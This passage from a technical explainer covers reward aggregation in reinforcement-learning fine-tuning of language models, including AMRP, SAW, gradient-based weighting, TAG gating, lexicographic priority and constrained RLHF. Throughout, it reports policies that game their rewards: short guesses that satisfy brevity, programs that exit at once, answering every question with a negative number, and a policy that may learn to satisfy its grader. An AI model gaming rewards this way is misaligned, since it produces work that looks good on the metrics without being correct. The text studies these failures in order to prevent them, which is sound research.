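AMRP's lower scores for format and length come mainly from the harder problems. On AIME, only 43% of its responses had the right format, probably because long workings reached the 3,000-token limit.

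The results are better evidence that AMRP prevents a large loss of accuracy than that it improves on the starting model. The score of 60.7 is the best of twelve combinations of settings, all compared on the same test problems. The other eleven ranged from 54.5 to 59.1 and averaged 57.4, only 1.5 points above the starting model. Each figure comes from a single training run, and AIME makes up a third of the mean with only 30 distinct problems, so differences of a few points may well be due to chance. For example, halving the strength of the volatility signal gave a lower score (54.5) than removing it (56.3).

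The size of the loss under fixed weights also depended on the training algorithm and the model. With PPO, an older algorithm than GRPO, accuracy was 54.3 under fixed weights and 57.8 under AMRP. With GDPO, it was 52.5 under fixed weights and 57.2 under AMRP. With a weaker starting model, DeepSeek-Math-7B, accuracy rose from 8.5 to 15.9 even under fixed weights, and to 18.6 under AMRP.

In a second experiment, models answered questions from retrieved passages, with one reward for correctness and one for citations. One passage named the correct answer, Rob Davies. The policy cited the relevant document and described the Department of Trade and Industry fluently, but never gave the name. AMRP averaged 59.1 across both rewards and two sets of questions with the Qwen model, compared with 51.0 for fixed weights. With a Llama model, it averaged 75.6, compared with 59.2 for fixed weights.

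Much of the Llama gain comes from correctness on 200 questions that call for long explanations. The score was 21.7 before training, 14.8 with fixed weights and 65.3 with AMRP. The Qwen model's score on the same questions rose only from 22.2 to 23.5. The automatic check that produced these scores also supplied the training reward, so the Llama policy may partly have learned to satisfy the check.

For open-ended chat, the rewards were ArmoRM's scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, which are highly correlated. Fixed weights raised the Qwen model's average from 57.9 to 78.9, and AMRP reached 79.5. When the rewards rise together anyway, adaptive weights have little imbalance to correct. (ArmoRM also did the final scoring, which makes even this small gain uncertain.)

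### Rules that disagree about which reward needs help

Other methods use similar statistics but set the weights differently. *DRBO* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) proposes two rules. The "inverse" rule divides each reward's target weight by its average score plus one, so low-scoring rewards gain weight. The "delta" rule gives more weight to rewards that have recently improved, on the theory that they have the most potential. AMRP does the opposite, reducing the weight of rewards that have recently improved.

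*SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) weights each reward by its standard deviation divided by its average. This reduces the influence of rewards that the policy has already mastered, whose remaining variation is mostly noise. Suppose four responses score 0.97, 1.03, 1.00 and 1.00 on a mastered reward, and 0.04, 0, 0 and 0 on one that the policy is starting to learn. If the two rewards are simply added, the noise in the first hides the progress on the second, and the GRPO advantage is zero for the response that made progress and +1.63 for the one that scored 1.03 by chance. SAW gives the new reward 99% of the weight, so the response that made progress ranks first.

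The next table applies each rule to the batch in the AMRP example, with weights that average 1. The DRBO rows omit the method's reward standardisation and its bonus for rarely sampled rewards. The delta row uses a temperature of 0.01.

| Rule | Accuracy weight | Format weight | Length weight | Score of [1,0,0] | Score of [0,1,1] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| DRBO inverse | 1.30 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 1.30 | 1.70 |
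| DRBO delta | 0.07 | 1.46 | 1.46 | 0.07 | 2.93 |
| SAW | 2.26 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 2.26 | 0.74 |
| AMRP | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 2.72 | 0.28 |

The inverse rule moves in the right direction but still scores the wrong answer higher, which may explain why its accuracy was only 43.5 in Yuan and colleagues' maths experiment. The delta rule did better, at 51.2, even though it gives the easy rewards more weight in this batch. That extra weight shrinks once those rewards stop improving.

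In their own tests on cited answers, Chen and colleagues found little difference between the rules and fixed equal weights, with the overall average changing by −1.0 to +1.5 points. On tool calling, He and colleagues report gains of 0.1 to 1.0 percentage points. In those runs, the policy learned correctness within about 30 steps and the format later, the reverse of the maths case, so a developer can't assume that the reward for the main task will be the slower one to learn.

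Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, adjust the weights using gradients instead of scores. A reward's gradient is the change to the model's parameters that would raise that reward fastest. At each step, their method multiplies a reward's weight by exp(c × I), where c controls how fast the weights change and I is the dot product of that reward's gradient with the sum of all the gradients. A reward gains weight if its gradient is large and points the same way as the others.

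In a model with two parameters, the gradients might be (2, 1) for accuracy, (1, 1) for clarity and (−1, 1) for conciseness. They sum to (2, 3), so the values of I are 7, 5 and 1. If c is 0.1 and the weights start equal, they become 0.42, 0.35 and 0.23. In the real experiment, the weight on conciseness soon fell to about 0.2, and most of the weight it lost went to accuracy. With GRPO, the method matched the best fixed weights on accuracy (83.6%) and used 650 tokens per answer, compared with at least 831 for the fixed weights. But agreement with other rewards raises a reward's weight, so two near-copies of the same reward will raise each other's weights.

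Some adaptive methods leave the ranking of responses within a group unchanged. In DVAO, Jiang and colleagues weight each normalised reward by its standard deviation. This cancels the normalisation, so responses rank as they do under the plain weighted sum. DVAO's higher accuracy than the plain sum (42.2% against 39.0% with a smaller model) must come from how much weight each prompt's group gets relative to the others.

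Lu and colleagues also propose a version that keeps the developer's weights but multiplies every response's total by the same factor, between 0.5 and 2. The factor is larger when the latest model has reached a new combination of scores. The standard GRPO formula cancels any common factor, so the accuracy changes they report with GRPO, from −0.7 to +1.8 points, may be due to chance.

### A better fixed weight

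Most of these comparisons use equal weights as the baseline, and equal weights are easy to beat. In *When Rewards Disagree*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to find events in videos and answer questions about them. For each group of responses, their method, GRAB, chooses the weights that make the weighted sum of the normalised rewards vary least. Rewards that nearly copy each other therefore split roughly one reward's weight between them. In the earlier example of two overlapping rewards and an independent one, the overlapping rewards get 0.26 each and the independent one gets 0.49.

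On one test of locating events, equal weights with GRPO scored 59.8%, GRAB scored 63.7%, and fixed weights that counted the task reward double scored 63.2%. On a general video test, the scores were 65.6%, 67.7% and 68.0%. Doubling the task reward's weight gave most of the improvement in accuracy, but GRAB used 13% to 39% fewer tokens than the hand-set weights and avoided the separate training runs needed to find them.

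Yuan and colleagues tried only one unequal set of fixed weights, 1.5 for accuracy and 0.75 for each of the others, and accuracy reached 45.9. They didn't try fixed weights as unequal as those AMRP can produce, so it is unclear how much of AMRP's advantage comes from changing the weights during training and how much from putting far more weight on accuracy.

### When a reward lags for a bad reason

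All the rules that give more weight to rewards with low scores are based on the assumption that a score is low because training has neglected that reward. A reward can also stay low because the task is too hard for the model, the scores are mostly noise, or the reward is wrong. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that AMRP does not check whether the rewards are valid.

Suppose a policy gets 60% of answers right, a broken second reward gives a point to one response in ten at random, and neither average is changing. AMRP's formula then gives accuracy a weight of 0.14 and the random reward a weight of 1.86. Accuracy accounts for only 1.5% of the variation in the total, compared with 73% under equal weights. The policy can't improve a random score, so the weight on it stays high and the policy learns almost nothing about accuracy. SAW has the same weakness. If the score of 0.04 in its example had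 been an accident, SAW would still have given it 99% of the weight.

A consistently wrong reward is more dangerous than a random one, because the policy can learn to score well on it. If a reward model favours long answers and the policy starts out concise, the reward starts low, and a rule that responds by raising its weight will train the policy to pad its answers.

Giving a reward extra weight can also fail when the reward seems reasonable. In *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026) trained models to turn written descriptions into business-process diagrams. Three automatic scores measured syntax, readability and faithfulness to the description, and faithfulness lagged. When they gave faithfulness three times the weight of the others for a Llama model that had already been trained on example diagrams, the faithfulness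 score fell from 0.594 to 0.564, and the number of valid diagrams fell from 102 to 38 out of 105.

The same change raised faithfulness from 0.546 to 0.588 in a Llama model that hadn't had that earlier training. The weights were fixed and each setting had only one training run, so the cause of the difference is unclear. But the experiment does show that putting more weight on a lagging reward won't necessarily raise it.

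A developer can reduce the risk by measuring the shortfall with something other than the training reward. For rubrics, *MetaRubric* (2026) uses a separate grading pass to find the criteria that the policy keeps failing before raising their weights. It pools criteria that play the same role, because failures on any single criterion are too rare to guide its weight. A cap on each weight would also have limited the damage from the random reward above.

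### Who decides what counts as balance

AMRP's shortfall signal counts rewards as balanced when their average scores are equal, but those averages depend on how the developer defined each reward. If the length reward had given full marks only up to 1,000 tokens, the same responses would have scored lower on average, and AMRP would have given that reward more weight.

The maths results also look different if balance is measured by the plain mean of the three scores. Fixed weights then beat AMRP by 75.4 to 66.8, and DRBO's delta rule beats both with 80.7. Someone who wants correct answers would choose the AMRP model, but a developer whose product cuts off every response at 3,000 tokens might not.

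Most of these methods let the developer set priorities. AMRP and SAW accept a separate set of priority weights, and *MetaRubric* starts from four grades of importance. In *JudgePanel* (2026), each reward's weight depends on how far its average is from a target score, so whoever sets the targets decides which rewards count as lagging.

These choices can matter more than the adaptive rule. When Chen and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on eight kinds of online shopping task, switching from equal weights to the inverse rule raised the average score from 34.7 to 36.3, still below the untrained model's 36.9. Doubling the target weight of one task, recognising product names and similar terms, raised it to 39.3.

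Lu and colleagues found that their methods helped little with two models whose answers always became less accurate as they got shorter. They leave open how to decide which reward should take priority when rewards conflict in this way.

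## Giving one reward priority over the others

Adaptive weights still let a high score on one reward make up for a low score on another. To prevent brevity from ever making up for a wrong answer, a developer can give correctness priority by counting brevity only when the answer is right. Li and colleagues, whose policy gave the bare answer "1", explain why this can be necessary and test a way to do it.

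### Why training settles on the easier reward

They model training on a single prompt, where the policy can give three kinds of response. The first earns nothing. The second favours the auxiliary reward, as a bare guess does. It always earns the brevity reward and is right with probability η. The third favours the primary reward, as writing out the working does. It is both right and short with probability η. If it isn't both, it is right but long with probability ρ, and otherwise earns nothing. They call η the compatibility of the two rewards and ρ the primary success rate.

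In their main example, ρ is 0.9, η is 0.1, and the developer's true reward is 0.9 × correctness + 0.1 × brevity:

| | Guess | Working |
|---|---|---|
| Right and short | 10% | 10% |
| Right but long | 0% | 81% |
| Wrong but short | 90% | 0% |
| Wrong and long | 0% | 9% |
| Average sum of the two rewards | 1.10 | 1.01 |
| Average true reward | 0.19 | 0.83 |

Guessing and working each give an answer that is both right and short in 10% of cases. In the other 90%, a guess always earns one point, while working earns one only nine times in ten. Under the plain sum, guessing therefore scores 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 points higher on average, although its true reward is less than a quarter of that for working.

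The main theorem covers every symmetric aggregation rule, meaning one whose total stays the same when the two rewards swap values. The rule must also give more for one satisfied reward than for none, and at least as much for two as for one. Li and colleagues prove that if η and ρ are both below 1, GRPO under such a rule drives the probability of guessing to 1, whatever the initial policy. The proof matches each guess with a piece of working that has the same luck. The guess always scores at least as much and sometimes more, so its average advantage is higher. As guesses become more common, they receive more of the updates, which increases their lead.

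Guessing may take over only after many updates. In a simulation that started with 45% working, 5% guessing and 50% useless responses, working became more common at first because it beat the useless responses. Guessing then took over, reaching 99% after about 10,000 updates. The theorem describes the average update repeated forever, so the takeover can be too slow to matter. With ρ at 0.5 and η at 0.8, it took a million updates in one simulation.

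The theorem does not cover MO-GRPO, which normalises each reward separately. In simulations with groups of eight and ρ at 0.9, policies trained with it ended up guessing when η was below 0.18. Above 0.18, the result depended on the starting policy.

### When this counts as hacking

Suppose the true reward gives weight w_P to the primary reward and w_A to the auxiliary one. Working then beats guessing by

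(1 − η) × (ρ × w_P − w_A)

so the result is hacking only if ρ × w_P is greater than w_A. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, that means any success rate above 11%. On harder prompts, the guess is better even by the developer's own standard, because working so rarely succeeds that a certain short answer is worth more. If only correctness matters, guessing is hacking whenever working has any chance of success.

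A developer who knows the true weights could train on them. In this model, that would be enough if training followed the average reward exactly, but GRPO does not, because it divides by the group's standard deviation.

### Why a small weight may not help

Suppose none of eight responses is correct and two of them are short. If brevity has a weight of 0.1, the two short responses score 0.1 and the other six score 0. The mean is 0.025 and the standard deviation is 0.043, so the short responses get an advantage of 0.075/0.043 = 1.73. A weight of 0.5 gives the same advantage. In general, if k of n responses earn the only reward that varies, each of those k gets an advantage of √((n − k)/k), whatever the weight.

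This changes when one of the six long responses is right. If correctness has a weight of 0.9 and brevity 0.1, that response gets an advantage of +2.62, while the short wrong answers get −0.13. A small weight on brevity therefore works on prompts that the policy sometimes gets right, but fails on prompts it almost never gets right. In experiments by Li and colleagues, the smaller model initially got 6.8% of its answers right. If every answer had that chance of being right, 57% of groups of eight would contain no right answer. The real share was probably higher, because right answers tend to cluster on the easier problems.

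The next table shows how large the auxiliary weight could be, as a fraction of the primary weight, before simulated training ended in guessing. No response in these simulations could earn both rewards.

| Success rate ρ | GRPO, starting mostly with working | GRPO, starting mostly with guesses | Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.5 |
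| 0.3 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.3 |

The zero means that even an auxiliary weight one thousandth the size of the primary weight was too large. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so its limit is ρ. This allows a larger auxiliary weight on hard prompts, but a prompt with a 2% success rate still needs an auxiliary weight below 2% of the primary one.

Giving the auxiliary reward a small weight had mixed results. Li and colleagues rewarded a 1.7-billion-parameter model for correct answers and added a deliberately flawed auxiliary reward for negative ones. At every auxiliary weight from 0.1 to 0.5, nearly all the model's answers ended up negative, and a smaller weight only delayed this. A 4-billion-parameter model resisted the same flaw at a weight of 0.1, but it collapsed into guessing when a reward for brevity had the same weight. *OrderGrad* (2026) subtracted at most 0.2 points for length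 from a one-point correctness reward, and its GRPO baseline also collapsed.

Liu and colleagues varied the weight of a length reward while training a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics. Cutting the weight from 1 to 0.5 hardly changed how many answers exceeded the length limit, under either GRPO or GDPO. The number rose clearly only when the weight was cut to 0.25. They conclude that when one reward is much easier to earn than the others, adjusting its weight is an unreliable way to set priorities.

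### Counting the other rewards only when the answer is right

The remedy that Li and colleagues propose is trust-anchored gating, or TAG. It makes one reward the anchor and multiplies everything else by it:

reward = anchor × (1 + sum of λₖRₖ) / (1 + sum of λₖ)

The sums run over the auxiliary rewards, and each λₖ sets how much an auxiliary reward adds once the response satisfies the anchor. With correctness as the anchor, brevity as the only other reward and λ = 1, the four possible outcomes score as follows:

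| Response | Average of the rewards | Weights 0.9 and 0.1 | Minimum of the rewards | TAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong and long | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong but short | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Right but long | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Right and short | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

TAG is the only rule here that gives no reward for a short wrong answer and some reward for a long right one. The earlier group had four short guesses, two long right answers and two long wrong ones, and separate normalisation gave the long answers an average advantage of −0.42. Under TAG, the two right answers each get +1.73 and the other six each get −0.58, so the long answers average +0.58 and the guesses average −0.58.

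Li and colleagues prove that if the primary reward is the anchor, GRPO now ends in the approach that favours the primary reward, whatever the starting policy. This holds for any positive λ, provided that ρ is above 0 and η is below 1. In the main example, the average TAG reward is 0.10 for guessing and about 0.51 for working.

The guarantee is weaker than a strict priority for correctness. Suppose full working is right 60% of the time and always long, while a terse method is right 40% of the time and always short. With λ = 1, TAG gives full working an average of 0.30 and the terse method 0.40, so it favours the less accurate one. The terse method scores higher whenever its accuracy is more than 1/(1 + λ) times that of the longer method. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that both approaches are right and short equally often.

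### Choosing the anchor

Usually the developer knows which reward matters most. When this is unclear, Li and colleagues train a separate copy of the model on each reward alone for 300 steps and pick the reward whose copy changed least. They then start the main training from the original model. The trial runs used an eighth of the usual batch size, so two of them added roughly 15% to the amount of sampling.

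The idea is that shortcuts are usually things the original model almost never did, such as answering every question with the same negative number, so a reward that encourages one will move the policy a long way. This movement is measured by the KL divergence from the original model, averaged over the trained copy's own responses and divided by their length in tokens. If training raises the probability of a response from one in a million to one half, the divergence before dividing by length is 6.2 nats. From a starting probability of one in a billion, it would be 9.7 nats. If the divergence were averaged over the original model's responses instead, it would be 0.69 nats in both cases, because the original model hardly ever produces the shortcut.

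The correctness reward moved the policy less than the auxiliary reward did in all eight pairings of model and auxiliary reward, by a factor of 2.8 to 23. If the divergence had been averaged over the original model's responses, the test would have selected brevity over correctness for the 4-billion-parameter model.

Little movement in a trial run doesn't prove that a reward is sound, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. If every response already satisfies a reward, the trial run doesn't move at all, and the test selects that reward as the anchor. Because the anchor then always equals 1, TAG becomes a sum of the other rewards again. A developer can avoid this by first checking that each reward varies within groups. A faulty correctness checker is harder to catch, and with one as the anchor, TAG would give full credit, including every auxiliary bonus, to any response the checker wrongly accepts.

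### What happened in mathematics

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, for 500 steps on hard maths problems with a limit of 512 tokens per response. One set of runs added the reward for answers under 200 tokens. Another added the reward for negative answers, which are correct on only about 5% of the problems. Pass@4 is the share of 1,498 new problems that the model solves at least once in four attempts.

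| Training reward | Pass@4 with brevity | Average tokens | Right and short | Pass@4 with negative answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 11.8% | 0.634 |
| Plain sum | 0.220 | 9 | 20.7% | 0.041 |
| Weights 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.213 | 9 | 20.0% | 0.616 |
| Minimum | 0.219 | 9 | 20.5% | 0.051 |
| Lagrangian | 0.222 | 9 | 20.6% | 0.040 |
| MO-GRPO | 0.217 | 9 | 20.2% | 0.021 |
| TAG | 0.581 | 175 | 33.2% | 0.632 |

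With the brevity reward, every method except TAG ended up producing nine-token guesses, including PG-OT, a method based on Pareto fronts. Guessing still beat the untrained model, whose pass@4 was 0.076. The untrained model's responses averaged 497 tokens, so the length limit probably cut most of them off before they reached an answer.

The minimum rule gives no reward for a short wrong answer, so its collapse has a different cause. It also gives no reward for a long correct answer, and the untrained model rarely finishes its working within 200 tokens, so lucky guesses are one of the few ways it can get any reward. With the negative-answer reward, the rule can give credit only on the 5% of problems whose correct answer is negative.

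The Lagrangian run, adapted from a constrained training method, automatically raised the brevity weight when fewer than half the responses were short and lowered it when more than half were. Once most responses were short, the weight dropped to zero within about twenty steps. The run continued on correctness alone but never recovered. Its accuracy on a single attempt was 20.6%, almost as high as its pass@4 of 22.2%, so the model must have given nearly the same guess each time, which left GRPO little to learn from.

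A KL penalty didn't solve the problem either. The policy trained on the plain sum still collapsed with a coefficient of 0.01 and barely learned anything with a coefficient of 1.

TAG cut the length of responses by 44% and kept most of the accuracy, with 43.8% of its answers right on a single attempt, compared with 50.3% after training on correctness alone. However, about 37% of its answers were short and wrong, up from 8%. TAG gives these answers no credit, but a policy that learns to shorten its working on problems where that succeeds will also do so on problems where it fails. In the smaller model, accuracy stayed between 25% and 28% for values of λ from 0.25 to 4.

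Li and colleagues also combined rewards for correctness, brevity and negative answers in one run. When the rewards were simply added together, all of Qwen3-4B's answers became short and negative, and 1.8% were right. With TAG, 45.2% were right, 66% were short and 4% were negative. TAG can therefore ignore a useless auxiliary reward and still benefit from a useful one, provided the anchor is sound.

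### Code, larger models and an exception

In programming, the primary reward was for passing every test. One auxiliary reward was for running in under 60 milliseconds, which some correct programs can do. Another was for finishing in under 3 milliseconds, which no correct program could do. For Qwen3-4B, pass@4 was 0.593 after training on correctness alone. Training on the plain sum of the primary and auxiliary rewards lowered it to 0.350 with the 60-millisecond reward and 0.108 with the 3-millisecond one. With the 3-millisecond reward, the model mostly wrote programs that exited immediately. TAG scored 0.595 with the 60-millisecond reward and 0.585 with the 3-millisecond one.

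With the 60-millisecond reward, TAG also reduced the average running time from 486 to 434 milliseconds. In one case, a model trained with TAG replaced a slow nested loop with a single pass through the data. The test set had only 185 problems, so the small differences between TAG and correctness-only training may be due to chance, but the losses under the plain sum are too large to be explained by chance.

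Training can appear to go well for a long time before accuracy collapses. With the negative-answer reward, a 30-billion-parameter model trained on the plain sum matched correctness-only training for most of the run, then fell to 4.4% accuracy, while TAG ended at 71.1%. With the brevity reward, which had a 512-token limit for this model, training on the plain sum repeatedly led the model to give short guesses and then recover. Its final accuracy was 57.9%, compared with 66.3% for TAG and 70.8% for correctness alone.

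The results for brevity were less clear with two Llama models. TAG reached 65.7% and 62.7% accuracy, well below the 76.6% that both models reached when trained on correctness alone. The Lagrangian method stayed above 60% on both models, and the minimum rule stayed between 55% and 62%. TAG's advantage was small because these models could apparently fit useful reasoning into the 128 tokens allowed, so they didn't always end up guessing when trained with ordinary rules.

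All the auxiliary rewards in these experiments were artificial, and some were chosen to be easy to exploit. Every reward was either 0 or 1. The experiments therefore show that the failure can happen with several models and tasks, but not how often it happens with the rewards developers normally use.

### Conditional rewards in other experiments

Liu and colleagues use the same idea under the name of conditional rewards. An easy reward counts only if a harder one reaches a threshold t:

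conditional reward = easy reward if hard reward ≥ t, otherwise 0

If the length reward counts only for correct answers, the sum of the correctness and length rewards is 0 for a wrong answer, 1 for a long correct one and 2 for a short correct one. This is twice the TAG reward with λ = 1, so the two methods are equivalent under GRPO, but not under GDPO, which normalises the conditional reward separately.

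In a 7-billion-parameter model, making the length reward conditional raised GDPO's accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, compared with 55.4% for the untrained model. The share of answers over the 4,000-token limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%, as expected when correctness comes first. On four easier tests, accuracy changed by between −0.4 and +1.9 points. With the conditional reward, lowering the length weight also steadily weakened the length limit, as a developer would expect. Weights may therefore be more useful for fine adjustment once a conditional reward has set the main priority.

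A further test used graded scores and a larger model. Jang, Campos and Qi (2026), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation*, trained a 30-billion-parameter model on correctness, a judge's rating of its reasoning, and a length score that fell gradually as answers got longer. They compared GDPO at three weightings with a gated reward, which has the same formula as TAG. Accuracy is the average over three maths competitions:

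| Training | Accuracy | Reasoning score | Conciseness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.711 | 0.719 | 0.785 |
| GDPO, equal weights | 0.559 | 0.640 | 0.886 |
| GDPO, correctness × 5 | 0.607 | 0.673 | 0.862 |
| GDPO, correctness × 25 | 0.700 | 0.717 | 0.810 |
| Gated on correctness | 0.734 | 0.739 | 0.799 |

The gated reward was the only one of the four to improve all three scores, but a large enough weight prevented most of the damage. This is probably because GDPO's last step divides by the standard deviation over the whole batch, so a weight still has an effect in groups without a right answer. Each row is a single training run, and Jang and colleagues didn't try weights above 25, so a better fixed weight may exist.

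### Strict orders of priority

A lexicographic order rules out trade-offs that a gate still allows among the developer's other rewards, and sometimes between those rewards and a little correctness. The name comes from how dictionaries sort words, where a later letter matters only if all the earlier ones are the same. In lexicographic reinforcement learning, the policy maximises the most important reward, then maximises the next one without giving up any of the first, and so on. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) gives algorithms that provably converge to such policies and uses them to impose safety constraints.

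Writing a strict priority order into a single score is easy to get wrong. *EvoIdeator* (2026) trains a model to propose research ideas and scores each idea on a checklist of five primary and four secondary items. The reward is the number of primary items satisfied if there are at least four, and the number of all items satisfied otherwise. The paper calls this lexicographic, but an idea that satisfies three primary and four secondary items scores 7, while one that satisfies everything scores only 5. Satisfying a fourth primary item would lower the first idea's score from 7 to 4. Counting secondary items only after four primary ones are satisfied would remove this reversal.

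Jang and colleagues train a specialist model for each set of related rewards instead of using a single score. A student model then writes its own responses and learns from the specialists by moving its word probabilities towards a specialist's at each point in the response. If a response is wrong, or is right but has worse reasoning than the average for its group of responses, the student learns from the specialist in correct reasoning. It learns from the specialist in conciseness only when a response passes both checks.

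Over three runs, this method's accuracy averaged 0.745, about as high as the reasoning specialist's, and it gained half as much conciseness as the conciseness specialist. It requires more training than a single gated run because it needs several trained specialists, so the two aren't directly comparable.

The lowest priorities can also end up with almost no training signal. If responses have an independent 50% chance of passing each of four earlier checks, only one in sixteen reaches the fifth. In a run with five ranked rewards, the student kept about 90% of the specialist's gain in accuracy, but its scores for checking its work and for efficiency were slightly below those of the untrained model. A strict order therefore works better for a few rewards, each a prerequisite for the next, than for a long list of preferences.

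### When right answers are rare

A gate gives every wrong answer the same score, so GRPO learns nothing from a group without a right answer. This is better than learning to guess, but it doesn't help the policy find a right answer. Li and colleagues trained a Llama model on problems it initially got right only about 6% of the time. Accuracy reached 20.1% with correctness alone, 17.9% with TAG and 17.2% with the plain sum, even though the model trained on the plain sum ended up giving bare guesses. When the task is this hard, the policy has little accuracy for a gate to protect. Jang and colleagues' method can still learn from a group without a right answer, because a specialist corrects every wrong response.

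Giving partial credit for the primary reward is a less demanding option. *What Broke & Why* describes an agent that answers questions by searching for information. Its reward included F1, which measures from 0 to 1 how closely the answer's words match the correct answer, and four other scores for support from the retrieved text, the number of searches, repeated searches and malformed commands. When these scores were combined in a weighted sum, the training score rose to about 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Doubling the maximum length didn't stop the collapse.

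The book replaces the sum with F1 + gate × (the other four scores), where the gate is F1/(1 + exp(−F1)). The gate is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 when F1 is 0.5, and 0.73 for a perfect answer. The book argues that a gate of only 0 or 1 would give no signal to an answer that is almost right, and reports that the smooth version ended the reward hacking. It also claims that updates need a differentiable reward, which is wrong because GRPO uses only the scores. The smooth gate helps because it distinguishes a near miss with good evidence from one without.

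Gating is riskier when an auxiliary score is a penalty. This formula deducts points for unnecessary searches when the answer is right, but not when it is completely wrong. A safety penalty would be skipped in the same way, even though it should count whether or not the answer is right. A developer can keep such penalties outside the gate, but must then give them their own weight. Li and colleagues leave open how to handle several rewards that are all essential. Giving credit only when a response satisfies all of them would bring back the problem with the minimum rule, because a response that satisfied all but one would earn nothing.

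## Stopping each reward where it ceases to track quality

A gate decides when a reward counts, but training can still push that reward too far. The usual remedy is to stop training early, which works poorly with several rewards because each stops tracking quality at a different point. Suppose one reward contributes d(1 − 0.1d) to quality and another contributes d(1 − 0.25d), where d is the policy's distance from the starting model, as in Gao's best-of-n formula. The first contribution peaks at 2.50 when d is 5, and the second at 1.00 when d is 2. Their sum peaks when d is 2.86, so the best single stopping point is too late for the second reward, whose contribution has fallen to 0.82, and too early for the first, whose contribution has reached only 2.04.

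A developer could instead stop the rewards one by one, setting each weight to zero when that reward's average reaches a chosen value. However, the developer would need to know the right value, and training on the remaining rewards may still push the stopped reward past it. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) addressed both problems in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, the first study of overoptimisation with combined reward models. They use the term "proxy point" for the value beyond which further increases in a reward are associated with lower quality.

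### Finding the proxy points

Moskovitz and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write the next line of everyday conversations from the DailyDialog dataset. Two rewards compared the model's line with the real one. METEOR measures how closely the two lines match in words, synonyms and phrasing. The intent reward gives one point if a classifier puts both lines in the same category, such as informing or asking a question. The team measured quality by averaging six other automatic metrics, three for overlap with the real line and three for the diversity of the text.

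They first trained on METEOR and intent separately, with five runs for each reward and no KL penalty. Quality rose and then fell for both rewards, and they took each reward's value at peak quality as its separate proxy point. Then they pooled the measurements from all ten runs, fitted a surface that predicts quality from both rewards, and took its highest point as the joint proxy point. This was 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent, which differed from the values found separately.

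Correlation between the rewards can explain such a difference. Suppose quality is x(4 − x) + y(4 − y), where x and y are the average values of two rewards. Quality is then highest when both are 2. If training on x alone also raises y by half as much, quality during that training is 6x − 1.25x², which peaks at x = 2.4. The developer would conclude that x is useful up to 2.4, although part of the improvement came from y. Training on y alone would lead to the same error, and a policy held at 2.4 on both rewards would have a quality of 7.68 instead of 8. If training on x lowered y, the proxy point found by training on x alone would be too low.

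The study doesn't show how the gap between separate and joint points depends on the correlation between rewards, because the team fitted only one pair. The surface is also a rough estimate, because they fitted a two-variable polynomial of degree 10, with 66 coefficients, to about 200 measurements. None of the runs reached the surface's highest point.

### Holding each reward at its target

Ordinary training maximises the rewards and penalises distance from the starting model. The constrained method reverses these roles. The policy stays as close as possible to the starting model, provided that each reward reaches its target:

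minimise KL(π, π₀) subject to vᵢ = θᵢ for every reward i

Here vᵢ is the policy's average score on reward i and θᵢ is that reward's proxy point. Without the targets, the best policy would be the starting model.

The standard way to solve such a problem is to combine everything into one expression, the Lagrangian:

−KL(π, π₀) + sum of ξᵢ × (vᵢ − θᵢ)

Each ξᵢ is a Lagrange multiplier, a weight that training learns alongside the policy. The policy's updates raise the expression and the multipliers' updates lower it, which gives the rule

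new ξᵢ = old ξᵢ + η × (θᵢ − vᵢ)

where η is a step size. Moskovitz and colleagues apply tanh(ξᵢ) as the actual weight, which keeps it between −1 and 1. Suppose both multipliers start at zero, η is 10, and the policy is below its METEOR target and above its intent target:

| Reward | Target | Average | Gap | New multiplier | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METEOR | 0.23 | 0.20 | +0.03 | +0.30 | +0.29 |
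| Intent | 0.48 | 0.50 | −0.02 | −0.20 | −0.20 |

The full rule also multiplies each gap by the slope of tanh, which is 1 at zero. A response with an advantage of +1 on METEOR and −1 on intent now gets +0.49 from the two rewards together, while one with +1 on both gets +0.09. The policy therefore moves towards better word overlap and away from further gains in intent.

AMRP also gives more weight to a lagging reward, but it compares each reward with the average of the others and never lets a weight reach zero. Here the targets come from measurements of quality, and a reward that exceeds its target gets a negative weight. The targets apply to the policy's average score rather than capping individual scores. Each response scores 0 or 1 for intent, so a target of 0.48 means that about 48% of responses should match.

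### Comparing the variants

Moskovitz and colleagues compared several ways of using the targets, all based on PPO:

| Method | What the policy aims for | Role of the targets |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | High weighted sum, with limited KL | None |
| PPO-SAT | Small squared distance from the targets, with fixed weights | The only goal |
| All-PPO | High weighted sum, with limited KL | Upper limits |
| μ-PPO | Closeness to the starting model | Lower limits |
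| ξ-PPO | Closeness to the starting model | Exact values |

The two methods that aim to stay close to the starting model, μ-PPO and ξ-PPO, produced the highest quality scores, with ξ-PPO slightly ahead at the end. The comparison was fair in computation because PPO and PPO-SAT each got ten preliminary runs to choose their weights, the same number the team had used to find the proxy points.

With μ-PPO, the intent reward kept rising past its target, which may explain the small difference. A lower limit can only reduce a reward's weight towards zero, so it can't bring the reward back down. All-PPO kept both rewards below their limits but did worse, probably because it maximises the same rewards that its constraints hold down. Its multipliers oscillated during training.

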